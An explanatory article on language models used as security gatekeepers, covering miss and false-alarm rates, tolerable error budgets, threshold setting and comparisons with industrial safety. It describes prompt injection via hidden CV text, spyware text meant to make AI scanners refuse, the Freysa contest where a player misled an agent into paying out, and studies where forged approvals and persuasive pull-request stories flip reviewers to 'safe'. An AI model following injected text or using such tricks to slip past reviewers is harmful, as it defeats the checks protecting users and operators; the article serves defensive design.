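# Language models as security gatekeepers: how to set, measure and bound the errors a system can tolerate

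## What a language-model gatekeeper does and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Organisations now use these models as security checks. A model reads a proposed change to a program, or a command that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to run, and returns a verdict on whether it is safe. A language model is a gatekeeper when its verdict decides, or helps decide, whether something passes a security boundary. The boundary can be any point where an item gains a new effect, such as where code becomes part of a product, a command reaches the internet, or a stranger's question reaches a model that could help with a cyberattack.

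Spam filters and virus scanners have guarded boundaries of this kind for decades, mostly with fixed rules and statistics. A language model can also consider what a text means and what its author seems to want. This ability introduces new kinds of errors, and the operator needs to know how often they happen, whom they harm and whether anyone would notice them.

### Reviewer, approver and triage filter

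The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the surrounding system uses it. A gatekeeper that acts as a reviewer only advises a person, who makes the decision. On GitHub, for example, Copilot comments on pull requests (proposed code changes) and states whether they look ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, that assessment does not count toward the approvals a project requires before merging. If Copilot overlooks a malicious line, the human reviewer can still catch it, provided they read as carefully as they would without Copilot. If Copilot objects to a harmless line, the reviewer loses a few minutes but can check the code and see the mistake.

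An approver's verdict can let something through the boundary. Copilot becomes an approver when an administrator enables a setting, off by default, that counts its approval toward the required number. A miss then has much more serious consequences, even if the model is the same.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer whose limits ordinary software enforces, and must ask for approval before it acts outside. A second model, Auto-review, can approve or deny these requests in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the same actions need approval as before. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within the company. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other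 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer route without asking the user, and the other 3 ended with a question to the user. If one of the 713 approvals was a mistake, it might well go unnoticed until it caused damage.

Companies that offer AI models to the public use approvers to screen incoming requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller models trained to sort text into categories, on every request to Claude Fable 5, and sends those that look like hacking or dangerous biology to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice when this happens and can report a wrong block. A miss produces no notice, and the attacker may be the only person who knows about it. Complaints will therefore tend to make an approver more lenient unless its operator looks for misses.

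A triage filter determines which items get further review. Microsoft offers an agent that closes security alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert malicious. *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026) describes how the security company Nextron Systems filters newly published software packages, which programmers download from public registries. Fixed rules select about 4,618 of the day's 114,000 packages, a language model resolves roughly 4,500 of those, and about 100 go to a person for review.

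Analysts see a triage filter's false alarms in their ordinary work, but not its misses, which are among the items it closed. Nextron Systems has reported more than 100 malicious packages so far, and acknowledges that this count does not show how many others matched no rule and went undetected. It also gives no miss rate for the 4,500 packages the model decides on each day. Security staff usually use "false positive" to mean a mistake by the detector that raised the alert, so if a triage filter labels a real attack a "false positive", that error is a miss.

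### Counting the errors

The miss rate is the share of harmful items the gatekeeper lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Statisticians call them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate. The base rate is the share of items reaching the gatekeeper that are harmful. The figures in this table are invented.

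| | Let through | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 4 (misses) | 16 | 20 |
| Harmless items | 931 | 49 (false alarms) | 980 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.7%. A gatekeeper that lets everything through has a higher accuracy, 98%, because it is right about all 980 harmless items.

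Balanced accuracy is harder to inflate. It averages the share of harmful items that the gatekeeper blocks and the share of harmless items that it passes, which gives 87.5% for the table and 50% for the gatekeeper that never blocks. Datadog, a maker of monitoring software, screens pull requests with a language model. It reports accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5% on a test set of several hundred changes. Even with accuracy that high, the model could have missed up to 13% of the harmful changes if it raised almost no false alarms, since 87% and 100% average to 93.5%.

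The share of blocks that are correct also depends on the base rate. Only 16 of the 65 blocks in the table are correct, so about three in four are mistakes. If only 2 of the thousand items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the gatekeeper would make one or two correct blocks and about 50 wrong ones. Base rates vary widely in practice. Microsoft estimates that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), so the base rate there is 10%. The known rate among new software packages is far lower. Nextron's hundred or so confirmed cases come from a feed that delivers 114,000 items every day.

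Many gatekeepers have an adjustable threshold, the level of suspicion at which they block. Lowering it in the invented example might cut the misses from 4 to 1 and raise the false alarms from 49 to 196. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, made up of probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Such precautions can make a model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a graduate-level science test when an older model answered the questions that the safeguards had blocked, and 56% when those questions counted as failures.

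A gatekeeper is better, and not just laxer, if it makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, which it attributes to finer discrimination. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) does not report the miss rate before or after the retraining, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from a looser threshold.

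Sometimes the model gives no usable verdict because it times out, garbles its output or declines to answer. The system fails open if it then lets the item through, and fails closed if it blocks it. The Codex reviewer fails closed on timeouts, malformed output and any other review error, according to the developers' note *Add guardian approval MVP*. For a triage filter, failing closed means sending the item to a person, as Nextron does with inconclusive packages. The choice matters more because attackers can try to cause these failures. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of malicious code that opened with text apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse the file. Rule-based checks still worked on it. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage at the model's provider stops all work that needs a verdict.

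### Prompt injection

Suppose a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then pastes in each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in data that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

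The title refers to an older flaw in programs that query databases using the language SQL. For years, attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms and got the database to execute them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent. A model receives its operator's instructions and the item under review as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data and train the model to give less weight to commands inside it. These measures lower an attacker's chances, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a component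 that has privileges and can be manipulated into using them for someone else.

A language-model gatekeeper's main job is to read text from possible attackers, whereas a chatbot encounters hostile text only occasionally. A gatekeeper could instead be a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any package whose installation script contacts an unknown address. The package's author may evade the rule with harmful behaviour it does not cover, and rules miss a good deal this way, but nothing the author writes in the package's description will change the rule's result. The author can try to get past a language model by disguising the harmful part, addressing the model directly, or both.

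### Test averages and chosen inputs

The main difficulty in judging a gatekeeper is that accuracy is averaged over a test set, while an attacker chooses the inputs. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), GPT-4.1 distinguished malicious packages from harmless ones with an F1 score of about 0.99. F1 combines recall (the share of malicious packages that are flagged) with precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious), and a perfect score is 1. The result applies to future attacks only if attackers keep writing packages like those in the test, and attackers who know that a model is screening packages have a strong incentive to write different ones.

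If a gatekeeper misses 1 harmful item in 100 and its misses are random, an attacker needs about 100 attempts for each success. But misses may cluster in certain kinds of input, and an attacker who finds one such kind can reuse it. The miss rate on that attacker's items may then be close to 100%, while the miss rate on the test set stays at 1%. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. The relevant measure against such an attacker is the worst-case miss rate, meaning the miss rate on the inputs that the strongest attacker considered would choose.

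Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of the synthetic prompt-injection cases in their test. Human and automated red-teamers, who attack a system before criminals do, still found cases in which they could mislead it into approving commands. The denial rate fell to 90.2% when the test set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, mainly, the developers write, because the additional misses were not serious enough to deny. They do not expect systems of this class to provide deterministic guarantees, which would hold whatever the input text contained.

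### Why organisations use gatekeepers anyway

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection and wants coding agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. That preference is reasonable where a fixed rule can do the job. In OpenAI's own snapshot, the sandbox was enough for about 93% of actions, which never needed a gatekeeper's verdict. Gatekeepers judge the rest, and for much of it the realistic alternative is review by a tired person or no check.

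The most obvious reason to use a language model as a gatekeeper is the volume of items to check. Microsoft says that an analyst can take up to 30 minutes to confirm that a reported email is harmless. If 10% of reports are malicious, analysts could spend up to 45 hours on the 90 harmless ones in every hundred. Nextron's model makes its first pass over about 4,600 packages for $2.88 a day.

Human approvers also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and cites approval fatigue as a reason for automating the decision. A careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of inattention. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved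 in advance every command beginning with "python", and such a command can do almost anything.

Some judgements are also hard to express as fixed rules. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the same command can be harmless in one task and unacceptable in another, depending on what the user asked for. Nextron gives an example from software packages, where programmers often store data as base64, an encoding that turns any file into plain text. A block of base64 in a test file is usually harmless, but one that the package decodes and runs during installation may be an attack. A simple rule flags both, while a model that sees the surrounding code can often tell them apart.

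These are good reasons to want a gatekeeper, but they are not evidence that a particular one is good enough. David C advises designers to assume that some risk of prompt injection will remain, and to consider not using a language model where the system's security cannot tolerate that risk.

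## Deriving a tolerable error rate from the harm at stake

A 1% miss rate may be excellent for one gatekeeper and ruinous for another, because the damage also depends on how many attacks arrive, what other defences they face and how much harm a successful one does. Before choosing a model, an operator can start from the loss the organisation can bear and work out the miss rate it needs.

### From a yearly loss to a miss rate

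An attack does damage if the gatekeeper misses it and the controls behind the gatekeeper fail too. The expected yearly loss is therefore the number of attacks, times the miss rate, times the chance that later controls fail, times the loss per success. Solving for the miss rate gives:

tolerable miss rate = tolerable yearly loss / (attacks per year × chance that later controls fail × loss per success)

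A hypothetical company receives 200 hostile code submissions a year. Its later controls fail to stop 10% of those that get past the gatekeeper, each successful attack costs $2 million, and the company can bear an average loss of $100,000 a year. Without a gatekeeper, it would expect to lose 200 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. Dividing $100,000 by $40 million gives a tolerable miss rate of 0.25%. At that rate, the gatekeeper lets through an average of one hostile submission every two years, and one attack succeeds every twenty years.

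| Change to the invented case | Tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.25% |
| 2,000 hostile submissions a year | 0.025% |
| Later controls fail 1% of the time | 2.5% |
| Later controls fail 50% of the time | 0.05% |
| Loss of $200,000 per success | 2.5% |
| Tolerable loss of $50,000 a year | 0.125% |
| 2 hostile submissions a year, and later controls fail 1% of the time | 250% |

A result above 100%, as in the last row, means the company could do without the gatekeeper, since its expected loss without it is only $40,000 a year. The other rows show that a tenfold improvement in any one input has the same effect on the tolerable error rate. Making later controls ten times more reliable, or limiting the loss from one successful attack, may be much cheaper than finding a language model that misses a tenth as many attacks.

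The chance that later controls fail is easy to underestimate because it should be estimated only for attacks that the gatekeeper has already passed. Those attacks are probably the subtler ones, and a human reviewer who sees the gatekeeper's approval may also read less carefully. If a control stops 90% of attacks in general but only half of those the gatekeeper has approved, the calculation should use a 50% chance of failure instead of 10%, which reduces the tolerable miss rate to a fifth of what the company first calculated.

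### Unknown inputs and irreversible harm

The number of attacks is usually the least certain input, because records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. An operator can avoid guessing it by measuring the miss rate and using the formula to calculate how many attacks would use up the budget. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured for the approver in its coding agent, Claude Code, each attack would cost the invented company an average of 0.17 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $34,000, so three attacks a year would use up its budget. Managers can often tell whether they face more than three attacks a year, even when they can't estimate the actual number.

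Chemical engineers assume a high failure rate for a control until the site proves a lower one. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, give the example of relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Several companies found that the relief valve failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers had left a neighbouring shut-off valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open, and a closed shut-off valve makes the relief valve useless. The committee writing the industry's guidebook decided that a site with this arrangement must assume a 10% failure rate until it installs something more reliable or an independent audit shows that fewer than 0.5% of the shut-off valves are wrongly closed.

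Some submissions may bypass a gatekeeper entirely. Suppose 1% skip the check because the model times out and the system fails open, or because an administrator has exempted certain users. If attacks are as likely to skip it as other submissions, the overall miss rate is at least 1%, even if the model never makes a mistake. An attacker who can cause the time-out pushes the rate much higher. An operator with no evidence about a later control should set its chance of failure to 100%, which cuts the invented company's tolerable miss rate to 0.025%.

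Irreversible harm needs a different calculation. In the invented case, an average loss of $100,000 a year means one loss of $2 million about every twenty years. A company that would not survive that loss cannot rely on the average. It should instead decide the highest frequency it could accept, and divide that by the number of attacks a year that would get through the later controls. If it could accept one such loss in a thousand years, the tolerable miss rate is 0.001 / (200 × 0.1), or 0.005%.

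Confirming an error rate as low as 0.005% would take tens of thousands of harmful test cases, and they would reveal little about new kinds of attack. A requirement that strict is therefore a sign that the decision should not rest on a language model. The operator can instead make the action reversible with backups or a delay, cap the amount at risk, or forbid the action by a fixed rule. Anthropic advises against using its approver in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

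### Where to set the threshold

The tolerable miss rate is a ceiling, and it takes no account of false alarms. To choose a threshold the operator must weigh both errors. Let p be the probability that a particular item is harmful. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

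(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule that also allows for the costs or benefits of correct decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs the invented company $20 of a programmer's time, and a miss costs it $200,000 on average because later controls stop nine out of ten misses. The threshold is 20 / 200,020, or about 0.01%, so the gatekeeper should block anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly everything it blocks will then be harmless.

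The right threshold depends on the stakes of each item. Elkan describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing an honest one, loses the full amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% on an honest payment. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper for a coding agent should be much stricter about a command that deletes a customer database than about one that edits a test file.

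Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent starting points. A security team might count a missed attack as a loss of $200,000 and a blocked one as a gain of $200,000. That counts the same money twice, so the threshold is half what it should be.

The rule requires accurate probabilities, and a language model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that an accurate ranking is enough. If the gatekeeper gives more dangerous items higher scores, the operator can try different cut-offs on labelled examples and keep the one with the smallest total loss. The software library scikit-learn has a tool that tunes a cut-off this way, using stated gains and losses. The chosen cut-off is reliable only for items like the labelled ones, and an attacker will try to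 make a harmful item score low.

The threshold with the lowest total cost may still produce more misses than the ceiling allows. Lowering the threshold further will reduce misses but cause more and more false alarms. If the organisation can't tolerate that many false alarms, it needs a better gatekeeper or stronger controls behind it.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real falls with the base rate of harmful items, and becomes very small when such items are very rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates the size of this effect for software that watches computer networks for intruders.

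Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers logged 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Several of the detectors researchers had tested by then had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this office.

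The same calculation works for agents. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful (an invented base rate), and the gatekeeper has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reports.

| | Let through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 17 | 83 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | about 995,900 | about 4,000 |

About 2% of the alarms are real. If the base rate were ten times lower, about 0.2% would be.

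Whether this matters depends on who receives the alarms. Axelsson had a human security officer in mind, and cited studies of power stations and factories which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 4,000 false alarms, the work would take more than 300 hours, and by the end that person would probably be dismissing the real ones too. Claude Code mostly avoids this by returning a refusal to the agent, which tries again and usually finds another way to do its task. Claude Code stops and asks a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

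When false alarms are that cheap, a gatekeeper can be wrong about most of what it blocks and still be worth having. Here it raises about 48 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. At the invented cost of $20 each, those false alarms cost less than $1,000, while a miss would cost $200,000. A stricter setting is harder to justify. Claude Code's approver begins with a fast filter that, used alone, would miss 6.6% of harmful actions and block 8.5% of harmless ones. Compared with the full system, it would catch about 10 more of the 100 harmful actions and raise about 81,000 more false alarms. Each extra catch would cost about $156,000, which is only somewhat less than the invented $200,000 cost of a miss. If harmful actions were half as common, each extra catch would cost twice as much, and the stricter setting would lose money.

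*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Under these policies, the organisation does not respond to each signal immediately. A triage filter might work this way, but an approver has to decide before the command runs.

A difference in base rate between the test set and live traffic also distorts a gatekeeper's probabilities. Developers often tune and test a gatekeeper on a set in which half the items are harmful. If it gives an item in that set a score of 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 that the item is harmful. If only one item in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, assuming that harmful and harmless items each look the same in live traffic as they did in the test.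 That assumption fails for harmful items when attackers change their methods.

When harmful actions are rare, the share of approved actions that are harmless overstates how well the gatekeeper works, as accuracy does. In the table, more than 99.998% of the actions that the gatekeeper let through were harmless, compared with 99.99% of all actions.

### The comparison with industrial safety

Engineers in chemical plants have long had to decide how reliable a protective device must be. For a device that rarely has to act, their basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required value as h / d, where h is the tolerable rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands on the device. This is the earlier formula without the monetary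 terms. The invented company can tolerate 0.05 successful attacks a year and faces 20 that would get past its later controls, so the required probability of failure is 0.05 / 20, again 0.25%.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts electronic safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
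|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 1% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1% to 0.1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.1% to 0.01% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.01% to 0.001% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A gatekeeper with a 17% miss rate lets through about one attack in six. It therefore cuts the risk about sixfold, less than the tenfold reduction needed for the lowest level. The invented company's 0.25% miss rate would cut the risk 400-fold, which is in the range of level 2.

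Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects companies to manage safety functions properly even when they reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* calls these functions "sub-SIL". HSE asks for a precise specification of what the function must do, independence from the ordinary control system where practicable, periodic tests for hidden faults, and control over changes. These requests would also be sensible for a gatekeeper, where a new model version or an edited prompt counts as a change.

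Plants rarely rely on a single device. Layer-of-protection analysis, which Bridges and Dowell helped originate in the 1990s, multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each protective layer. The result is accurate only to about a factor of ten. For the invented company with a 17% miss rate, 200 × 0.17 × 0.1 gives 3.4 successful attacks a year, which is 68 times the limit of 0.05. Adding another layer that failed once in a hundred times would reduce the figure to 0.034, which is within the limit.

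The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Bridges and colleagues call this the most important rule, and do not let an analyst count the same work group twice in one scenario. One of them has seen organisations split a single safety system in two on paper, which made it look more reliable because the calculation ignored the parts both halves shared. A company makes a similar mistake if it asks the same language model for two opinions and multiplies the miss rates. Chambers (2016), presenting the British regulator's view, adds that the method is poorly suited to complex systems, because significant dependence between failures breaks its assumptions.

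Another mismatch is the frequency of demands. Abrahamsen (2010) notes that the low-demand category covers systems that have to act at most once a year, while a gatekeeper may face hundreds of attacks in that time. The testing company Intertek (2026) explains that engineers measure dangerous failures per hour for busier systems. On that scale, the lowest level begins at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A gatekeeper that faces 200 attacks a year and misses 17% of them fails 34 times a year, so the sixfold figure understates how far it falls short.

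The failure probabilities in these calculations describe random hardware failures, as *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) explains. Engineers can estimate them from the records of many similar valves, because a pressure surge is no more likely on a day when the valve is stuck. The most serious difference is that an attacker seeks out the inputs on which the gatekeeper fails, so the average of 17% may be far too low. Axelsson reports an early sign of this from tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

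For deliberate attacks, the formula should use the gatekeeper's worst-case miss rate. Its average miss rate is not enough to justify a safety integrity level.

The engineers' practice of investigating near misses does apply to gatekeepers. Bridges and colleagues think a plant should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every loss, and estimate that the industry actually reports about 2. An attack that passes the gatekeeper but fails at a later control is a near miss, and direct evidence about the gatekeeper's miss rate.

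### When an attack pays

The formula for the tolerable miss rate takes the number of attacks as given, but attackers who want money respond to the odds. For them an attack is worth trying while

chance of success × gain > cost per try

Suppose attackers gain $50,000 from a successful attack on the invented company, much less than the $2 million it costs the victim. With a 17% miss rate and later controls that fail 10% of the time, each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success and is worth an average of $850 to them. If an attempt costs $5, attacking is profitable until the chance of success falls below 0.01%, which would require a miss rate below 0.1%. The company could also make attempts more expensive, for example by accepting submissions only from verified accounts and closing an account after a clear attack. Neither measure will deter someone who wants to do damage for its own sake, or a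 government for which the money is trivial.

Researchers have begun to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual attack success rate counts a success equally whether it took one query or the whole budget, and gives less credit to successes that needed more queries. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per target by the success rate to get the effort per success, then scores a defence by how many times it multiplies that figure. If a defence cut the success rate from 80% to 20% and doubled the average effort, it would score 8. But the score leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. If an attack costs one cent, an eightfold increase won't deter someone who could gain $50,000.

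*COGNITION* (2025) makes a similar estimate for models that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. It multiplies the price of a model call by the expected number of attempts. It limits the estimate to attackers whose chance of success is the same on every try, since those who learn from rejected attempts may pay less.

In a public contest in November 2024, developers gave a language model called Freysa control of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to do so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player misled the model about the purpose of its payment function and received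 $47,316.05.

Accounts of the contest differ slightly on the sums. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts the price of the last message at $449.22, while Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives $444.36 and a prize of around $45,000. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) gives a higher prize of $47,000. Calculating from the fee rule alone gives a last price of about $420 and a pool of about $37,000. Players paid in the cryptocurrency ether, whose dollar value changes, and the pool may also have held money at the start.

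On any of these figures, a message at the end was worth its price to a player with more than about a 1% chance of winning. The price had risen about 45-fold, but this did little to discourage a good attempt because most of each fee went into the prize. Calculated from the fee rule alone, the break-even chance fell from about 2% after 100 messages to about 1% by the end.

Freysa refused 481 of 482 attempts, a miss rate of about 0.2%, which would have met the invented company's ceiling of 0.25%. But Freysa faced more than twice as many attempts as the company, had no later control behind it, and could lose the entire prize through a single miss. The average also hides differences between the attempts. The fee rule implies that players spent about $53,000 in total, more than the prize, while the winning message cost less than $450. The model's instructions and source code were public, as Willison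 notes, so players could study the defence before paying.

The developers ran two more rounds, and players won both. In the second, the developers capped the fee at $20 to attract more people, and the pool reached $12,920.08. A $20 try was then worth making if it had about a 0.15% chance of winning the pool. An operator who makes tries cheaper, or puts something more valuable behind the same gatekeeper, should expect more attacks and recalculate the tolerable miss rate.

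## Finding and limiting what the attacker controls in the gatekeeper's input

Besides code, a pull request contains a title, a description, comments and an author's name, and often a claim that the tests passed or that somebody has already approved the change. None of this affects what the code does when it runs, but it can affect the verdict of a model that reads it. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, 2026) point out that PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same message as the code. Operators can't stop attackers from writing persuasive text, but they can decide how much of it the gatekeeper reads.

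### Listing the channels

A channel is any route by which text reaches the model. The operator should list every channel and who can write to it, then decide for each one whether to remove it, independently verify the claims it carries, or accept the risk.

The list has to cover what the model can look up as well as what the operator sends it. A review agent that searches the web reads pages that anyone can publish, and one that browses a project's earlier pull requests reads text from everyone who has contributed.

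For each channel, the operator should assume that the writer is an attacker. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the author of a pull request controls the changed code, the title and description, and every comment, document and test that the change adds or edits. They trust only the review system and the project as it stood before the change. They treat all authors this way because a reviewer cannot infer anyone's intent and an attacker may have taken over an honest developer's account. The author's name is often unreliable too, since an attacker may be able to enter someone else's name and email address on a change that has no cryptographic signature. Shahriar and colleagues cite a finding that 95.4% of users do not sign their changes.

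For a pull request, the finished list might look like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code and new tests | The author | Accept the risk, since the gatekeeper has to judge them |
| Title, description and commit messages (notes saved with the code) | The author | Remove from the security review |
| Code comments | The author | Remove from at least one review |
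| Author's name | The author, unless the project requires signatures | Remove, or take it from the platform's login record |
| Claimed test results | The author | Run the tests on the project's own system |
| Cited approvals | The author | Look them up in the platform's records |
| Other people's remarks on the pull request | Anyone with an account | Remove |
| Existing code and review instructions | The project's maintainers | Read them from the version before the change |

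Removal works best when ordinary software deletes the text before the model runs, because no wording can get around a deterministic control. Asking the model to ignore the text is much less reliable. For each of eight models, Shahriar and colleagues took code the model had correctly judged vulnerable and added a forged author, a reassuring note and a list of passed checks, without changing the code itself. The verdict flipped to "safe" for 97% of the samples with one of Meta's Llama models, 45% with Gemini 2.5, 33% with GPT-5.2 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers explicitly warned the models that the surrounding text might come from the person submitting the code, the attack's success rate fell to 6% on Gemini and 9% on GPT but rose to 25% on Claude. It was still 39% to 88% on the five open-weight models.

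Verifying a claim means checking it against a source that the attacker can't write to. If a description mentions an earlier approval, ordinary software can check on the platform whether that approval exists, who gave it and which code it covered. Running the tests is better than believing a report that they passed, though it proves little if whoever wrote the code also wrote the tests.

The operator has to accept the code itself as a channel the attacker controls, and attackers can adapt it too. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) studies attackers who rewrite their code so that it appears to fix the problems the reviewer raised.

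The same procedure applies to other gatekeepers. For example, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool outputs from the input to Claude Code's approver.

### Claims the reviewer cannot check

Some false claims are much more effective than others. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 past fixes for publicly known security flaws, so that each change put the flaw back. They used language models to write 15 kinds of description for each change, which gave 2,250 pull requests. One kind presented the change as a cleanup of confusing code. Others presented it as already approved by the maintainers, required by other software, or needed to end an outage affecting customers. Eight review agents, which could read and search the project's files, decided whether to approve. Their instructions did not mention security.

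The most effective descriptions relied on evidence that the agents could not see. When the description said that the change merely carried out an earlier approval, or that other software required it, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. The three strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected more than about 70% under every kind of description. Claims that an agent could check against the change itself were less effective. If the description cited new tests and the change contained none, even GPT-5.4-nano, one of the weakest agents, often detected the mismatch.

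GLM-5's mistakes were due to the descriptions attached to the code as well as the difficulty of the code itself. The claim of prior approval worked better on GLM-5 than any other description. GLM-5 rejected more than 80% of the changes that got past it this way when the same code came with other descriptions.

Some claims took effort to check. A description might say that a deleted security check was redundant because another part of the project did the same job. The agents had the tools to look for that other part, but they often repeated the pull request author's explanation and approved the change. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend that the system first extract the claims a pull request makes, then test each against the code, the project's history or outside evidence. The gain comes from making the second step compulsory, because an agent may not check claims when checking is optional.

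The rates from this benchmark come from a deliberately difficult subset of pull requests. Melo and colleagues first ran two cheap agents, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on all 2,250 pull requests. They dropped the 1,188 that both agents rejected and kept the 1,062 that at least one approved. This filtering lowers the rejection rates, most of all for the two cheap agents, which are also among the eight in the results.

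Suppose a cheap agent rejected 35% of the subset, or about 372 changes. It had also rejected all 1,188 dropped changes, so its rejection rate on the full set would be 1,560 out of 2,250, or 69%. A strong agent that rejected 90% of the subset and all of the dropped changes would reject 95% of the full set. The gap between the two agents would be 55 points on the subset but 26 points on the full set. An operator should therefore not take the miss rate for the previous section's formula straight from a filtered benchmark.

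The filter probably does not explain why some stories worked better than others. It removed more of the changes presented as tidying-up than of those presented as already approved, so the difference between the two would most likely be even larger in the full set.

An attacker would also favor whichever of the 15 stories worked best against the agent being targeted. The agent based on Grok Code Fast was most vulnerable to the appeal about suffering customers, with which it rejected only 10% of changes. DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected about 80% with the same appeal. Each agent's miss rate on its own worst story is therefore the figure closest to a worst-case miss rate. For Grok Code Fast, that is about 90%.

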